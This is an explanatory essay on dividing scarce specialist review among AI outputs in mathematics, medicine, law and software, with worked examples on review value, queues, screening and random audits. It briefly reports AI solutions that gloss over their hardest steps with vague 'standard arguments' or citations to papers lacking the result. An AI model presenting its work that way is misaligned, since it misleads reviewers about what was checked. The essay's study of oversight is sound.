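# Allocating scarce specialist reviewers across AI outputs in fields with few experts

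## Why qualified review of AI work is scarce and uneven

AI systems now write far more mathematical proofs, medical answers, legal drafts and software bug reports than qualified people can check, so someone has to decide which of these outputs a qualified person will read. An output here is one piece of AI work that someone could check, such as a single proof or diagnosis. A specialist is a person qualified to judge outputs in a given field, and a generalist is a competent reviewer without that qualification. The review budget is the total number of reviews, or hours of review, available in a period. Dividing this budget is hard because outputs differ and specialists are unevenly spread across fields. The most damaging mistakes can occur in fields where hardly anyone could spot them.

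### Cheap to produce, slow to check

In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a non-profit project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems ten problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly, and its whole run cost $36, or $3.60 per problem. Thirty expert reviewers met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the five systems' answers. If all of them worked both days, they spent sixty working days on at most fifty answers, or more than a day per answer. They also scored exposition and attribution, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), so judging only correctness would have taken less time, but it would still have cost a good deal more than $3.60 per answer. Results on open problems are far more expensive to produce. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026)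 puts the compute behind each one in OpenAI's October 2026 release of manuscripts at very roughly $100 to $1,000.

Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that AI has made plausible papers much easier to write without making them comparably easier to check. Writing one used to take expertise and a lot of labour, so the effort itself acted as a rough filter. A reader can judge from the surface whether a text is plausible, but to find out whether it is valid, they have to identify the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, and test whether the evidence supports the claims. Anyone who wants to rely on the text without trusting somebody else's verdict has to repeat this work.

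Some features of AI work make this problem worse. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's June round, in which thirty mathematicians graded 39 AI solutions. The referees repeatedly found that the systems explained routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the result. A reader who checks only a few easy steps will therefore think too highly of the solution. Correct answers can also take a long time to review. Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, writes that some were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them.

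The obvious response is to have another AI system throw out the bad work first. This helps, but when good outputs are rare it leaves a surprising amount to read. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, work out how much. Let p be the share of outputs that are valid, r the share of invalid outputs that the filter rejects, and f the false-rejection rate, meaning the share of valid outputs that the filter wrongly discards. The number of outputs a specialist must read for each valid one that survives is then

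1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f)).

On a set of research-level proofs, a method from Nie and colleagues using the small model GPT-5-mini rejected 60% of the invalid proofs while wrongly rejecting 5% of the valid ones. If one output in a hundred were valid, a specialist using that filter would still read about 43 outputs for each valid one, down from 100 without it. Nie and colleagues chose weak models to imitate problems beyond the checker's ability, so a stronger model would do better on these proofs. Machine checking also costs money. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test set of AI-written misinformation, it cost about 18 US cents for an automated agent to fact-check an article that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for 1.4 cents. For the cheapest generators, checking an article cost more than 100 times as much as writing it.

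Mathematics has one large exception. In the programming language Lean, a small program called the kernel can check every step of a suitably written proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 as seventeen million lines of Lean, written with Claude. Independent participants and the organisations behind Lean certified it within about a day, without a journal referee. People still had to check that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and they still have to understand why it is true. No comparable program can check a diagnosis or a legal opinion. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) notes that in medicine, law, finance and security-critical software, regulation, professional standards or risk management requires a person to approve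 the work before anyone uses it.

### Risk, popularity and the qualified pool

When people argue about which outputs "need" review, they often run three quantities together.

Risk is the chance that an output is wrong multiplied by the harm if nobody catches the error. A 1% chance of an error that would do 500 units of harm is a risk of 5, and so is a 50% chance of an error that would do 10 units.

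An output's popularity is how readily reviewers agree to review it. This depends on how curious they are about it, how much credit they would get, how tedious the review would be and how famous the problem is, so the riskiest outputs are not necessarily the most popular.

A field's qualified pool is its available specialists and the number of reviews they can do in a given period. Three specialists who can each do four reviews a month make a pool of twelve monthly reviews. An output can be very popular with generalists even when no specialist is available to review it.

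Fukui's own experience shows how much popularity can differ from the other two. In 2026 Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, sent a number theory journal a long manuscript that claimed to settle an open problem about magic squares. The journal's reviewer declined to look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle mistake and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. Specialists existed, but the high chance of error put them off. (Fukui did find a gap when he tried to write the argument in Lean.) A few months later, dozens of people rebuilt the Riemann hypothesis proof on their own machines within a day. The comparison is imperfect because rebuilding a Lean archive takes different skills from reading a manuscript, but people were clearly more enthusiastic about the rebuilding.

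In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) gives reasons to expect this reluctance to be common. He writes that AI solutions are often cryptic and needlessly complicated, and that going through one carefully can be "exceptionally unpleasant and time-consuming". Mathematicians also give less credit for polishing or following up a discovery than for making it. This is one mathematician's account of his profession, and he expects the norms to change, perhaps quickly.

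Suppose an AI writes a ninety-page proof that a new encryption scheme is secure, using a corner of algebra that five people know well. A hospital network is about to protect its patient records with the scheme, and a gap in the proof could expose millions of them. Checking the proof would take a specialist weeks of tedious reading and earn a line of thanks at best. The five people have other work, so together they can do perhaps two reviews a year. An elegant AI proof about a famous puzzle might attract fifty readers in a single month, so the number of volunteers is a poor guide to which proof most needs review.

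### What a review is for

Where reviews should go also depends on their purpose, and there are at least three purposes worth separating.

The most familiar purpose of review is to catch and repair errors. This purpose favours reviewing high-risk outputs, and review works only if the reviewer finds the error and someone fixes it before anybody relies on the output. The harm a review prevents per unit of cost therefore depends on the output's risk and on whether the error is found and fixed in time.

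Estimating an error rate requires choosing outputs differently than when the goal is to catch errors. Suppose a hospital has an AI system read a thousand scans, and its doctors recheck the hundred that look most suspicious. If thirty are wrong, the overall error rate is at least 3%, but the doctors can't tell from those hundred scans how much higher it is. An unbiased estimate requires randomly chosen outputs, which means spending specialist time on many that are probably fine. If 5% of outputs are wrong, reviewing a hundred at random will find only about five errors, but it will give a fairly useful estimate of the error rate.

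Review can also deter careless submissions. People who submit AI work can check it first, and may do so more carefully if they are likely to be penalized for a bad submission. Suppose that skipping this check saves a submitter two hours, and that the penalty for being caught with an error is equivalent to losing forty. Skipping the check is no longer worthwhile if it raises the chance of being caught by more than five percentage points. Specialists can create this deterrent by reviewing only a small share of outputs, provided that submitters cannot predict which ones will be read and that errors carry a real penalty.

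In October, First Proof tried penalizing incorrect solutions, which waste referees' time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, explains that an incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank or an admittedly partial one received zero for correctness. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some problems unanswered, but it had not taken part in June under the older scoring, so there is no way to tell whether the penalty was the reason.

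These purposes conflict. Sending every review to the riskiest outputs is a sensible way to catch errors, but submitters in low-risk fields will soon learn that nobody checks their work, and nobody will know the error rate in those fields.

### Coverage gaps and their causes

A coverage gap is a field, or a group of outputs, that gets too few qualified reviews to catch its errors or estimate its error rate. Having forty generalists read an output doesn't close the gap if none of them could have recognised the mistake.

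Sometimes qualified review is scarce because no specialist exists. An AI system can combine techniques from fields that no single person has mastered together. One problem in First Proof's June round, on random processes that evolve in space and time, came close to this. Its contributors reported that their own proof had required "the right mix of people", some with the main idea and others with the technical estimates. Abouzaid and colleagues still found referees who could judge the AI answers to it, so review can be possible even when the knowledge is spread across several people. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, is a harder case. Cohn observes that the wider mathematical community has not been able to fully understand it. A few people may still be able to judge it, since Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix identified what they regard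 as an irreparable gap in 2018, though Mochizuki rejects their reading.

In other fields specialists exist but are overloaded. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 47,127 mathematics listings on the preprint server arXiv from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. How much of this increase AI caused is uncertain. From a comparison with other fields, they estimate that mathematics listings were about 12% higher than they would otherwise have been, and they infer AI's role from the timing and from who is submitting. Whatever the cause, if reviewer capacity stays fixed, a third more manuscripts leaves each with about three quarters of the attention. New authors could take on some of the reviewing, but the number of active authors grew by only 17.2%, and a new author may not be qualified to review.

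The remaining cause is that specialists are available but choose other work or are assigned to it. The number theorists who would not have searched Fukui's manuscript are an example of choice. An editor, an employer or assignment software can produce the same gap by sending specialists to the largest backlog. From outside, this can be hard to distinguish from overload. For the June round, Abouzaid and colleagues needed several rounds of invitations to confirm three referees for each problem, and a refusal looks much the same whether the mathematician was overloaded or not interested.

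The right remedy depends on why review is scarce or uneven. Better pay or more credit may persuade a specialist who prefers other work to do reviews, but it will not produce a specialist this month in a field that has none. A rough diagnosis requires knowing how many reviews the available specialists could do, how many they did, and which outputs they reviewed.

### An example with three fields

Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 outputs each week in three fields and can pay to review 100 of them. A review costs the same in every field, and for simplicity we first assume that it finds any error in the output. Harm is measured in arbitrary units.

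| Field | Outputs a week | Share wrong | Harm per missed error | Risk per output | Expected harm with no review | Most reviews specialists can do |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 900 | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 45 | No limit |
| B | 80 | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 40 | 80 |
| C | 20 | 20% | 20 | 4 | 80 | 4 |

Field A has most of the outputs and 45 of the 57 errors expected each week. Using every available review on field A would still leave 800 of its outputs unread. The specialists could read every output in field B, so if errors there slip through, it is because the reviews went elsewhere.

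Field C produces 2% of the outputs but almost half of the expected harm, 80 units out of 165. One output in C carries as much expected harm as eighty in A. C's specialists can review only four of its twenty outputs a week, however much the organisation is willing to spend, and the sixteen they don't review carry 64 units of expected harm. Four reviews a week are also too few to estimate the field's error rate reliably. If each output in C has an independent one-in-five chance of being wrong, all four reviewed outputs will be correct in about 41% of weeks, and a manager who saw only those weeks could easily mistake C for the safest field.

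## What a specialist's review is worth

Field C's specialists can read only four outputs a week. Ranking outputs by risk isn't enough to choose those four, because a review removes more of the risk from some outputs than from others.

### From risk to review value

Take one output in field C, which carries a risk of 4 units. A specialist who would notice 80% of the errors in that field could prevent at most 3.2 units on average. Suppose that in three cases out of four someone then corrects or withdraws the output in time, which brings the figure down to 2.4. If the review takes two hours, the specialist prevents 1.2 units of harm per hour. Written out,

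review value = (chance of error × harm × chance that this reviewer catches the error × chance that someone fixes it in time) / cost.

The chance of catching an error depends on the reviewer as well as the output. A generalist who notices only 20% of the errors in field C would prevent 0.3 units per hour on the same output. The formula should also count only the harm that the review would prevent. If an automated test will find a software bug tomorrow morning anyway, a specialist who finds it tonight prevents only one night's harm.

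*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar score for AI answers, r·c·h/q, where r is the chance that the answer is wrong, h is the severity of the error, q is the cost of the review, and c is roughly how easily a reviewer could act on the error. The factor c is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for whether the evidence shows what needs changing and one for whether there is a single clear correction. A wrong figure taken from a table gets 1 for both. A claim that goes beyond its evidence gets 0.3 for both, for a c of 0.09, because a reviewer may see that the claim goes too far without knowing exactly what it should have said.

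Park and colleagues treat an overstretched claim as twice as severe as a wrong figure. But at equal cost, an answer with a 90% chance of overstretching scores 0.9 × 0.09 × 2, or about 0.16, while an answer with a 40% chance of a wrong figure scores 0.40. The reviewer should therefore check the answer with the possible wrong figure first, although it is less than half as likely to be wrong. These values are assumptions that Park and colleagues set by hand for a benchmark, so the example illustrates the logic but provides little evidence about real reviewers.

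The score has two problems when applied to specialised work. It has no separate term for whether the reviewer would notice the error, although the ability to notice errors is the main difference between a specialist and a generalist. It also gives a higher score to errors that have a clear correction, although withdrawing an output can be just as useful as correcting it. A gap in the proof behind a hospital's encryption scheme may be impossible to repair, but a specialist who finds it can still stop the hospital from relying on the scheme.

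A reviewer's chance of catching an error can also depend on how common the reviewer believes errors are. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model reviewed drafts and could look up the underlying figures. When the experimenters told it that 3% of drafts contained errors, though the true rate was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they told it the true rate, it looked something up every time. Across the whole experiment, it corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed one. It missed 16 errors, all in reviews where it looked up no such line. The experiment tested one model with its costs written into its instructions, and people may behave differently. But if they respond similarly, telling specialists that a field is safe will make their reviews of it less valuable.

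### When ranking is enough

If every review takes the same amount of time and specialists have time for a hundred, the best plan is to calculate how much harm each review would prevent and do the hundred that would prevent the most. This relies on some conditions, most of which Park and colleagues spell out. The estimated chances of error have to be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the outputs rated 30% likely to be wrong are wrong. The harm scores have to be proportional to the harm, so that a 20 is ten times as bad as a 2. Losses also have to add up, which fails if ten outputs rest on the same faulty lemma. The first review that exposes the lemma may prevent the harm from all ten, and the other nine reviews then add very little.

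The problem is harder when reviews take different amounts of time, because an unfinished review helps nobody. Suppose a specialist has ten hours. Reviewing output X would take six hours and prevent 12 units of harm, or 2 per hour. Reviews of outputs Y and Z would each take five hours and prevent 9 units, or 1.8 per hour. Someone who ranks by value per hour starts with X, then has four hours left, which isn't enough for Y or Z. Choosing Y and Z instead prevents 18 units rather than 12. Computer scientists call this a 0–1 knapsack problem, in which each item is either packed whole or left out, and the aim is to fit the most value into a limited space.

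Ranking by value per hour is still a good shortcut when reviews are short compared with the budget, because the loss cannot exceed the value of the first review that doesn't fit. An organisation with thousands of ten-minute reviews can ignore the problem. A field where five people do two reviews a year between them should compare whole combinations of reviews, which it can do by hand.

A ranking also doesn't determine when to stop reviewing. A review is worth doing only if the harm it prevents outweighs the specialist time it takes, so each kind of output has an error rate below which it makes sense to skip review. *Counting the Bandages* recommends supporting any claim that a task needs no review with error-free audits, numbering about three divided by that rate. For a rate of 1%, that is 300 audits, or 75 weeks of work for field C's specialists.

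### A review has to be able to change a decision

The formula so far assumes that people use an output unless a reviewer objects. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) starts from the more general point that a review has value only if it can change what someone does. A specialist may know a great deal that the AI system doesn't, but the organisation gains nothing from asking if it would take the same action whatever the specialist reported.

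To make this exact, let b be the organisation's belief before the review, that is, the probability it gives to each possible state of the output, such as valid or wrong. Let R(a, b) be the expected reward of action a under that belief, and let V(b) be the highest expected reward among the available actions. Call the action that achieves it a₀. The reviewer then gives a verdict s, which changes the belief to bₛ. Shah and colleagues define boundary regret as V(bₛ) − R(a₀, bₛ), the amount the organisation would lose by sticking to a₀ after hearing the verdict. Writing E for the average over possible verdicts, weighted by how likely each one is, the identity is

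E[V(bₛ)] − V(b) = E[V(bₛ) − R(a₀, bₛ)].

The left side is the value of the information in the review, which is the organisation's expected reward when it can respond to the verdict minus its expected reward when it must act without a verdict. The right side is the expected boundary regret.

The proof assumes that the organisation updates its beliefs correctly, so its possible beliefs after the verdict average out to its belief before the review, and E[bₛ] = b. The expected reward of a fixed action is its reward in each state weighted by the probability of that state, so it averages in the same way, and E[R(a₀, bₛ)] = R(a₀, b). Since a₀ was the best action before the review, R(a₀, b) = V(b). Replacing V(b) on the left side with E[R(a₀, bₛ)] gives the right side. Boundary regret is never negative, so the review is worthless exactly when a₀ remains a best action after every possible verdict.

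Shah and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. They credit the underlying idea to earlier work, including a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, and add a way to use it to decide which cases a person should review.

An organisation must choose whether to release or withhold an output in field C. Releasing a wrong output causes a loss of 20 units, and suppose that withholding a valid one causes a loss of 10. With a 20% chance of error, the average loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 from releasing and 0.8 × 10 = 8 from withholding, so without a review the organisation releases the output. It would withhold the output only if the chance of error were above one third.

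A specialist catches 80% of errors and never rejects a valid output. The chance of a "wrong" verdict is 16%, and after that verdict, releasing the output would lead to a loss of 20 units, while withholding it would lead to no loss. If the verdict is "fine", the chance of error falls to about 5%, and releasing is still best. The expected boundary regret is 0.16 × 20 = 3.2, which equals the risk times the chance of catching an error.

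Suppose a generalist reviews the output instead and flags 20% of wrong outputs but also 15% of valid ones. A flag raises the chance of error from 20% to 25%. This is still below one third, so the organisation releases the output whether or not it is flagged, and the review has no value. The simple formula would give it a value of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

The generalist's review becomes useful again if the organisation has a third option, such as passing flagged outputs to a specialist. A specialist's review of a flagged output would be worth 0.25 × 20 × 0.8 = 4 units, compared with 3.2 units for an output picked at random. The identity takes the list of actions as given, so anyone using it has to get that list right first.

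If a wrong output did 50 units of harm instead of 20, the expected loss would be 10 units from releasing an output and still 8 from withholding it. The organisation would then withhold by default, as many do in medicine and law, and the specialist's job would be to clear valid outputs for use. A review would be worth 6 units because it would reduce the expected loss from 8 to 2. The error-catching formula gives 0.2 × 50 × 0.8 = 8, which is too high because the organisation would not have released the errors anyway.

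The same expertise can thus be valuable or worthless, depending on the stakes. Suppose a radiologist's reading raises the probability of a disease from 30% to 60%. If correctly treating a sick patient matters as much as correctly leaving a healthy one alone, the threshold for treatment is 50%, and the reading changes the decision. If correct treatment matters five times as much, the threshold is about 17%, and the doctor would have treated anyway. If it matters a fifth as much, the threshold is about 83%, and the doctor still wouldn't treat.

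Similar reasoning applies to parts of an output. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) ask which aspects of a document a person should judge when an AI system has already scored them all. Under a linear model, the answer depends on how much the person's judgment varies in ways the AI score doesn't predict, and on how much that variation affects the final outcome. A large disagreement alone isn't a reason to ask a person, because it may be predictable. If the AI system always rates clarity two points higher than people do, one can subtract two points without asking anybody.

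Shah and colleagues' identity omits the cost of review, which must be counted separately. Their figure is also an upper limit, since people may misread or ignore a verdict. They also warn that if estimates of the stakes are wrong or disputed, the method will assign too little review to some groups of people. For example, if a hospital understates the harm of a missed diagnosis in one group of patients, their cases may never seem close enough to the decision threshold to justify a specialist's time. The identity also counts only a review's value for the decision at hand, and leaves out its value in revealing the field's error rate or making submitters more careful.

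### The three fields with imperfect reviewers

If specialists in the three-field example catch 80% of errors instead of all of them, and someone fixes every error they catch, a review is worth 0.04 units in field A, 0.4 in B and 3.2 in C. This assumes that costs and the budget of 100 reviews a week are unchanged.

| Plan | Reviews in A | Reviews in B | Specialist reviews in C | Generalist reviews in C | Harm prevented |
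|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In proportion to volume | 90 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 13.2 |
| If reviewers were interchangeable | 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 96.0 |
| Best plan with specialists only | 16 | 80 | 4 | 0 | 45.4 |
| Generalists added in C | 0 | 80 | 4 | 16 | 57.6 |

Allocating reviews in proportion to volume prevents only 13.2 of the 165 units of expected harm, though it may look fair. If any reviewer could judge any field, the best plan would cover all of C and B and prevent 96 units. But C's specialists can do only four reviews, so the best specialist-only plan does those four, covers B, and uses the remaining 16 reviews on A, where they prevent just 0.64 units in total. Because of the limit on C's specialist reviews, this plan prevents less than half of the 96 units.

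If generalists catch 20% of the errors in C, each of their reviews there is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units, twenty times as much as a specialist's review in A. Moving the 16 reviews from A to C therefore raises the total to 57.6. On these assumptions, the move would still increase the total if generalists caught just over 1% of C's errors.

The example also shows how much an extra specialist review is worth. Under the specialist-only plan, swapping one of the reviews in A for a fifth specialist review in C would prevent another 3.16 units a week, while paying for a 101st review would prevent another 0.04. Once generalists cover the rest of C, an extra specialist review there still prevents another 2.4 units. This organisation would gain far more by recruiting one more qualified person than by buying more of the kind of review it already has.

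These conclusions depend on rough guesses about harm, but they can hold even if the guesses are fairly inaccurate. A specialist's review in C would be worth less than one in B only if the harm per error in C were below 2.5 units, an eighth of the assumed 20.

False alarms could matter more. About 12.8 of the 16 outputs that generalists would read in C are valid. If generalists wrongly rejected a quarter of those, and each rejection caused 4 units of harm through delay or lost work, the false alarms would cause 12.8 units of harm a week and cancel out all the harm that the generalists prevented. It would then have been better to keep their reviews in A. The example also treats all outputs in a field as equally risky, but specialists could use a good risk estimate to choose which four to read in C. The final plan leaves A with no reviews, so the organisation would have no warning if A's error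 rate rose from 5% to 30%.

### What waiting does to the value

The calculation treats each week separately, but outputs that nobody reads this week may join a queue for the next, and waiting lowers the chance that someone can fix an error in time. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, therefore concludes that sending an action to a human reviewer doesn't provide real oversight if the expected wait is longer than the time in which people can still undo the action.

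As a specialist's workload approaches capacity, waiting times rise slowly at first and then very quickly. Suppose one specialist can complete an average of four reviews a week and takes outputs in order of arrival. Under the standard assumptions of random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, the average time from arrival to completed review is one week if three outputs arrive per week, and five weeks if 3.8 arrive. If an error can be fixed only within two weeks of arrival, the share of outputs reviewed in time falls from 86% to 33%. Accepting about a quarter more work therefore halves the number of reviews completed in time, from about 2.6 a week to 1.3.

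Reviewing one case delays every case behind it, and that delay counts against the value of the review. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, call this the shadow price of capacity. In their model, the risk threshold for sending a case to an expert should rise as the backlog grows, because each new case then delays more of the others. The threshold should fall when the AI system becomes less reliable. These two adjustments conflict because a failing AI system produces more cases for experts just as their queue is filling up. They find that beyond a certain load, no rule can both maintain safety standards and keep the queue finite.

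Screening outputs before people see them can relieve the queue. Lin and Zhang model a workflow in which AI workers produce outputs, an AI judge may screen them, and people make the final decision. Anything the judge or a person rejects goes back to the workers. The aim is to get as many outputs as possible through human review per unit of time, with more weight on the more important kinds.

In one numerical case, five AI workers each produce 20 outputs per unit of time and get 30% of them wrong. Three judges can each screen 30 outputs, rejecting 10% of the correct ones and passing 20% of the wrong ones. A person can read ten. About seven of those ten are correct without the judges and about nine with them, so the same person approves roughly 30% more work.

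How much screening is best depends on the number of people:

- With up to about six reviewers, every output should go through a judge, because human time is the bottleneck.
- Between about six and seven, the judges work at full capacity and the surplus goes straight to people.
- Between about seven and ten, the system should screen less even though the judges have time to spare. The AI workers are now the bottleneck, and every false rejection takes up time they could have spent on a new task.
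- From ten upwards, people can read everything and screening only creates rework.

A field with few specialists will usually be in the first situation, so it should screen as much as possible, as long as the judge is better than chance.

The model also determines which kind of output to screen first when there aren't enough judges. Lin and Zhang compare a strict judge, which rejects 15% of correct outputs and passes 10% of wrong ones, with a lenient judge, which rejects 5% and passes 40%. When people are scarce, the strict judge's outputs should come first, because 95% of what it passes is correct, compared with 85% for the lenient judge. When AI workers are scarce, the lenient judge's outputs should come first, because mistaken rejections waste the workers' time, and 16% of the lenient judge's rejections are mistakes, compared with 28% of the strict judge's.

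Some of the model's assumptions fit specialist review badly. In the model, human reviewers are interchangeable and never make mistakes, so the problem in field C can't arise. A rejected output also gets another attempt with the same chance of success. In practice, if an AI system finds a difficult proof by luck and won't find it again, a false rejection could lose the proof for good. The advice to screen heavily is therefore safest for routine work that the system can easily redo.

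### Limiting what gets in

A system that screens outputs still needs to limit how much work it starts. Lin and Zhang's policy admits a new task of a given kind only while the number already in progress is below a target. In their simulations, a policy with the same screening rule but no such limit got just as many outputs approved, but its queues kept growing. Limiting new tasks also avoids paying for AI outputs that will then wait months for a specialist.

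*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito 2026) applies this idea to institutions that anyone can submit to, such as patent offices and journals. Their review workload, which is the number of submissions multiplied by the review time each one needs, has to stay within the reviewers' available time. If workload grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, workload eventually exceeds capacity, however much slack there was at first. With 30% annual growth in workload and otherwise flat capacity, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years.

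Naito proposes a cap on review time, for example 100 hours a week across all reviewers. Ordinary-sized submissions from people within their allowance join the queue directly. Larger ones must go through a slower route that takes up the submitter's time. A computer can measure size by counting things such as pages, patent claims and references. Nobody assesses the content at this stage, because an AI assessor would make mistakes and a human one would use up the time the cap is meant to protect.

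The cap protects reviewers from overload, but to control the backlog, the institution must also admit no more work than reviewers can finish. If demand started equal to capacity and grew by 30% a year while capacity stayed flat, the institution could admit only about 27% of the work after five years. Naito's simulation suggests that the full scheme would delay overload by a median of three years compared with better staffing and tools alone. The simulation relies on assumed figures, and most of the advantage disappears if submitters learn to get around the page-and-claim counting within about six years. Naito considers a limit on submissions per verified person the more robust part of the scheme. arXiv introduced such a limit in 2026, set at two submissions a month.

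A cap that ignores content may turn away valuable work. A short, worthless paper would go straight into the queue, while the ninety-page encryption proof would take the slower route. In Naito's example of that route, someone submitting a very large document might have to wait in an office for 16 hours, which would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away. Naito acknowledges these drawbacks. He offers the wait only to show that such a route could exist, and suggests quotas or lotteries where the burden would be too great. He also argues that the realistic alternative is worse, because overloaded reviewers ration their attention anyway by skimming or by trusting familiar names.

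The objection is strongest when one cap covers every field. If the organisation with three fields filled its 100 places by lottery, it would review about 90 outputs in A, 8 in B and 2 in C, and prevent 13.2 units of harm. Separate lotteries with 16 places for A, 80 for B and 4 for C would prevent 45.4 units. Identifying an output's field takes far less expertise than judging whether the output is right, although submitters might mislabel their work to get into a less crowded field. Setting places by field would avoid most of the loss in this example, but it wouldn't help the organisation find the most important outputs within C.

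The organisation also has to decide what to do with outputs that don't get reviewed. *SARC* requires a system to refuse an action by default if no reviewer can reach it in time. Releasing all 16 outputs in C that specialists can't read would cause 64 units of expected harm a week. Withholding them would lose 128 units of value a week, because about 12.8 are valid and each is worth 10 units to its users, so releasing them is the better choice. If a wrong output did 50 units of harm, releasing them would cause 160 units of expected harm, and refusing by default would be better.

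## How many reviews each field should get

Releasing field C's sixteen unread outputs was the better choice only because their assumed error rate of 20% was below one third. Someone has to estimate that rate, and the reviews that prevent the most harm are often poor evidence about it. How many reviews a field should get therefore depends partly on what the organisation needs to know about its unread outputs.

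### What triage leaves unknown

Triage means ranking outputs and giving the review budget to those at the top. It can prevent a lot of harm, but the top outputs aren't typical, so reviewers can't use the errors they find there to estimate how many remain in the rest. The same was true of the hospital's hundred most suspicious scans.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports an audit of LinkedIn records labelled by the AI model Qwen. About 91% of the bias in the resulting statistical estimate came from cases Qwen had failed to flag. The 90% interval was wide, from 57% to 99%, but anyone who checked only the flagged records would have found none of these cases.

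A field that specialists never review produces no evidence of risk. A ranking based on past errors therefore keeps that field at the bottom, where it gets no reviews that could reveal errors.

### Weighting a random audit

In a random audit, chance decides which outputs specialists review, with known probabilities. These can differ from one output to another, as long as the person analysing the results corrects for them. The standard correction, inverse-probability weighting, goes back to Horvitz and Thompson's *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952). Each error counts as one divided by the probability of reviewing that output:

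estimated number of errors = sum of (1 / probability of review) over the errors found.

If a wrong output has a one-in-ten chance of review, it adds ten to the estimated total when a specialist reviews it and nothing otherwise. On average it adds one, so the estimate is unbiased.

Suppose the hospital's doctors find 30 errors among the 100 most suspicious scans, then recheck a random 90 of the other 900 and find two more. Each of the 30 counts once, and each of the two counts ten times because the doctors checked only a tenth of those scans, so the estimated total is 50. If the doctors had ignored how they chose the scans and applied the raw rate of 32 in 190 to all 1,000, they would have estimated 168.

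The estimate of 50 is still imprecise, since one more error among the 90 would have raised it to 60. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that very small probabilities make this imprecision worse. With a 1% chance of review, a single error adds 100 to the total. Weighting also requires knowing the probabilities, and nobody knows them when volunteers choose what to read. Fifty volunteer reviews of popular proofs are therefore weak evidence about the proofs that volunteers avoided.

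Weighting a random audit toward outputs that look suspicious based on past errors can make its estimates less accurate. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) tested this in simulations with pools of 4,000 records and about 100 audits. The typical estimation error was 0.066 when sampling by past error, compared with 0.058 when every record had the same chance of being audited. A targeting method designed to tolerate misleading predictions had an error of 0.056, only slightly better than giving every record the same chance.

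An organisation can run triage and random audits together. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, study a stream of AI decisions with confidence scores. An expert reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and spot-checks a random share of the rest. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold a lot, because it represents other errors that nobody reviewed. An error found below the threshold lowers it a little. If at most 10% of errors may escape review and the spot-check rate is also 10%, one spot-check error raises the threshold as much as 80 below-threshold errors lower it.

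The share of errors that escape review provably stays within (1/η + 1/γ)/n of the target, where η sets the size of the threshold's steps, γ is the spot-check rate, and n is the expected number of errors so far. This holds however bad the confidence scores are. With η and γ both at 0.1, the margin is 20/n. Field A produces 450 errors in ten weeks, so its margin is about 4 percentage points. Field C produces only 40, so its margin is 50 points, which is too wide to be useful. The method also requires an expert to be available whenever a score falls below the threshold, which isn't the case in Field C.

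Random checks also have to continue after the system appears to work. In *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026), an AI model labels cells in tissue samples, and a pathologist reviews a random 10% of each batch. The results determine which of the remaining labels can skip review. Up to 70% of cells skipped review while the overall error rate stayed below the 10% target. The mix of cells changed abruptly from one part of a slide to another, so a rule tuned on one region could fail in the next.

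An acceptable overall error rate can also hide a very high error rate for a rare cell type. If that type makes up 2% of cells, getting every one of them wrong adds at most two percentage points to the overall rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a version that controls errors separately within each type.

### Neyman's allocation rule

Jerzy Neyman (1934) worked out how to divide a fixed number of random checks among groups to estimate the total as precisely as possible. Let N be a field's number of outputs, n its number of reviews, and S the standard deviation of its outputs, a measure of how much they vary. If a share p of outputs is wrong and the rest are right, S = √(p(1 − p)).

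Ignoring a correction for small fields, each field adds (N × S)²/n to the expected squared error of the total. One more review reduces this by about (N × S)²/n². If that reduction is larger in one field than in another, moving a review there helps, so at the best split the reductions are equal. This happens when

n is proportional to N × S.

If reviews cost more in some fields than in others, the rule also divides each field's share by the square root of its cost per review, as *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* explains. A field where each review costs four times as much as in an otherwise identical field gets half as many reviews.

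Suppose again, for simplicity, that a review finds every error. In the three-field example, N × S is about 196 for A, 24 for B and 8 for C, so out of 100 reviews, A gets about 86, B 10.5 and C 3.5. This is close to the 90, 8 and 2 they would get in proportion to their size, and it makes the estimated number of errors only about 1% more precise than the proportional split does.

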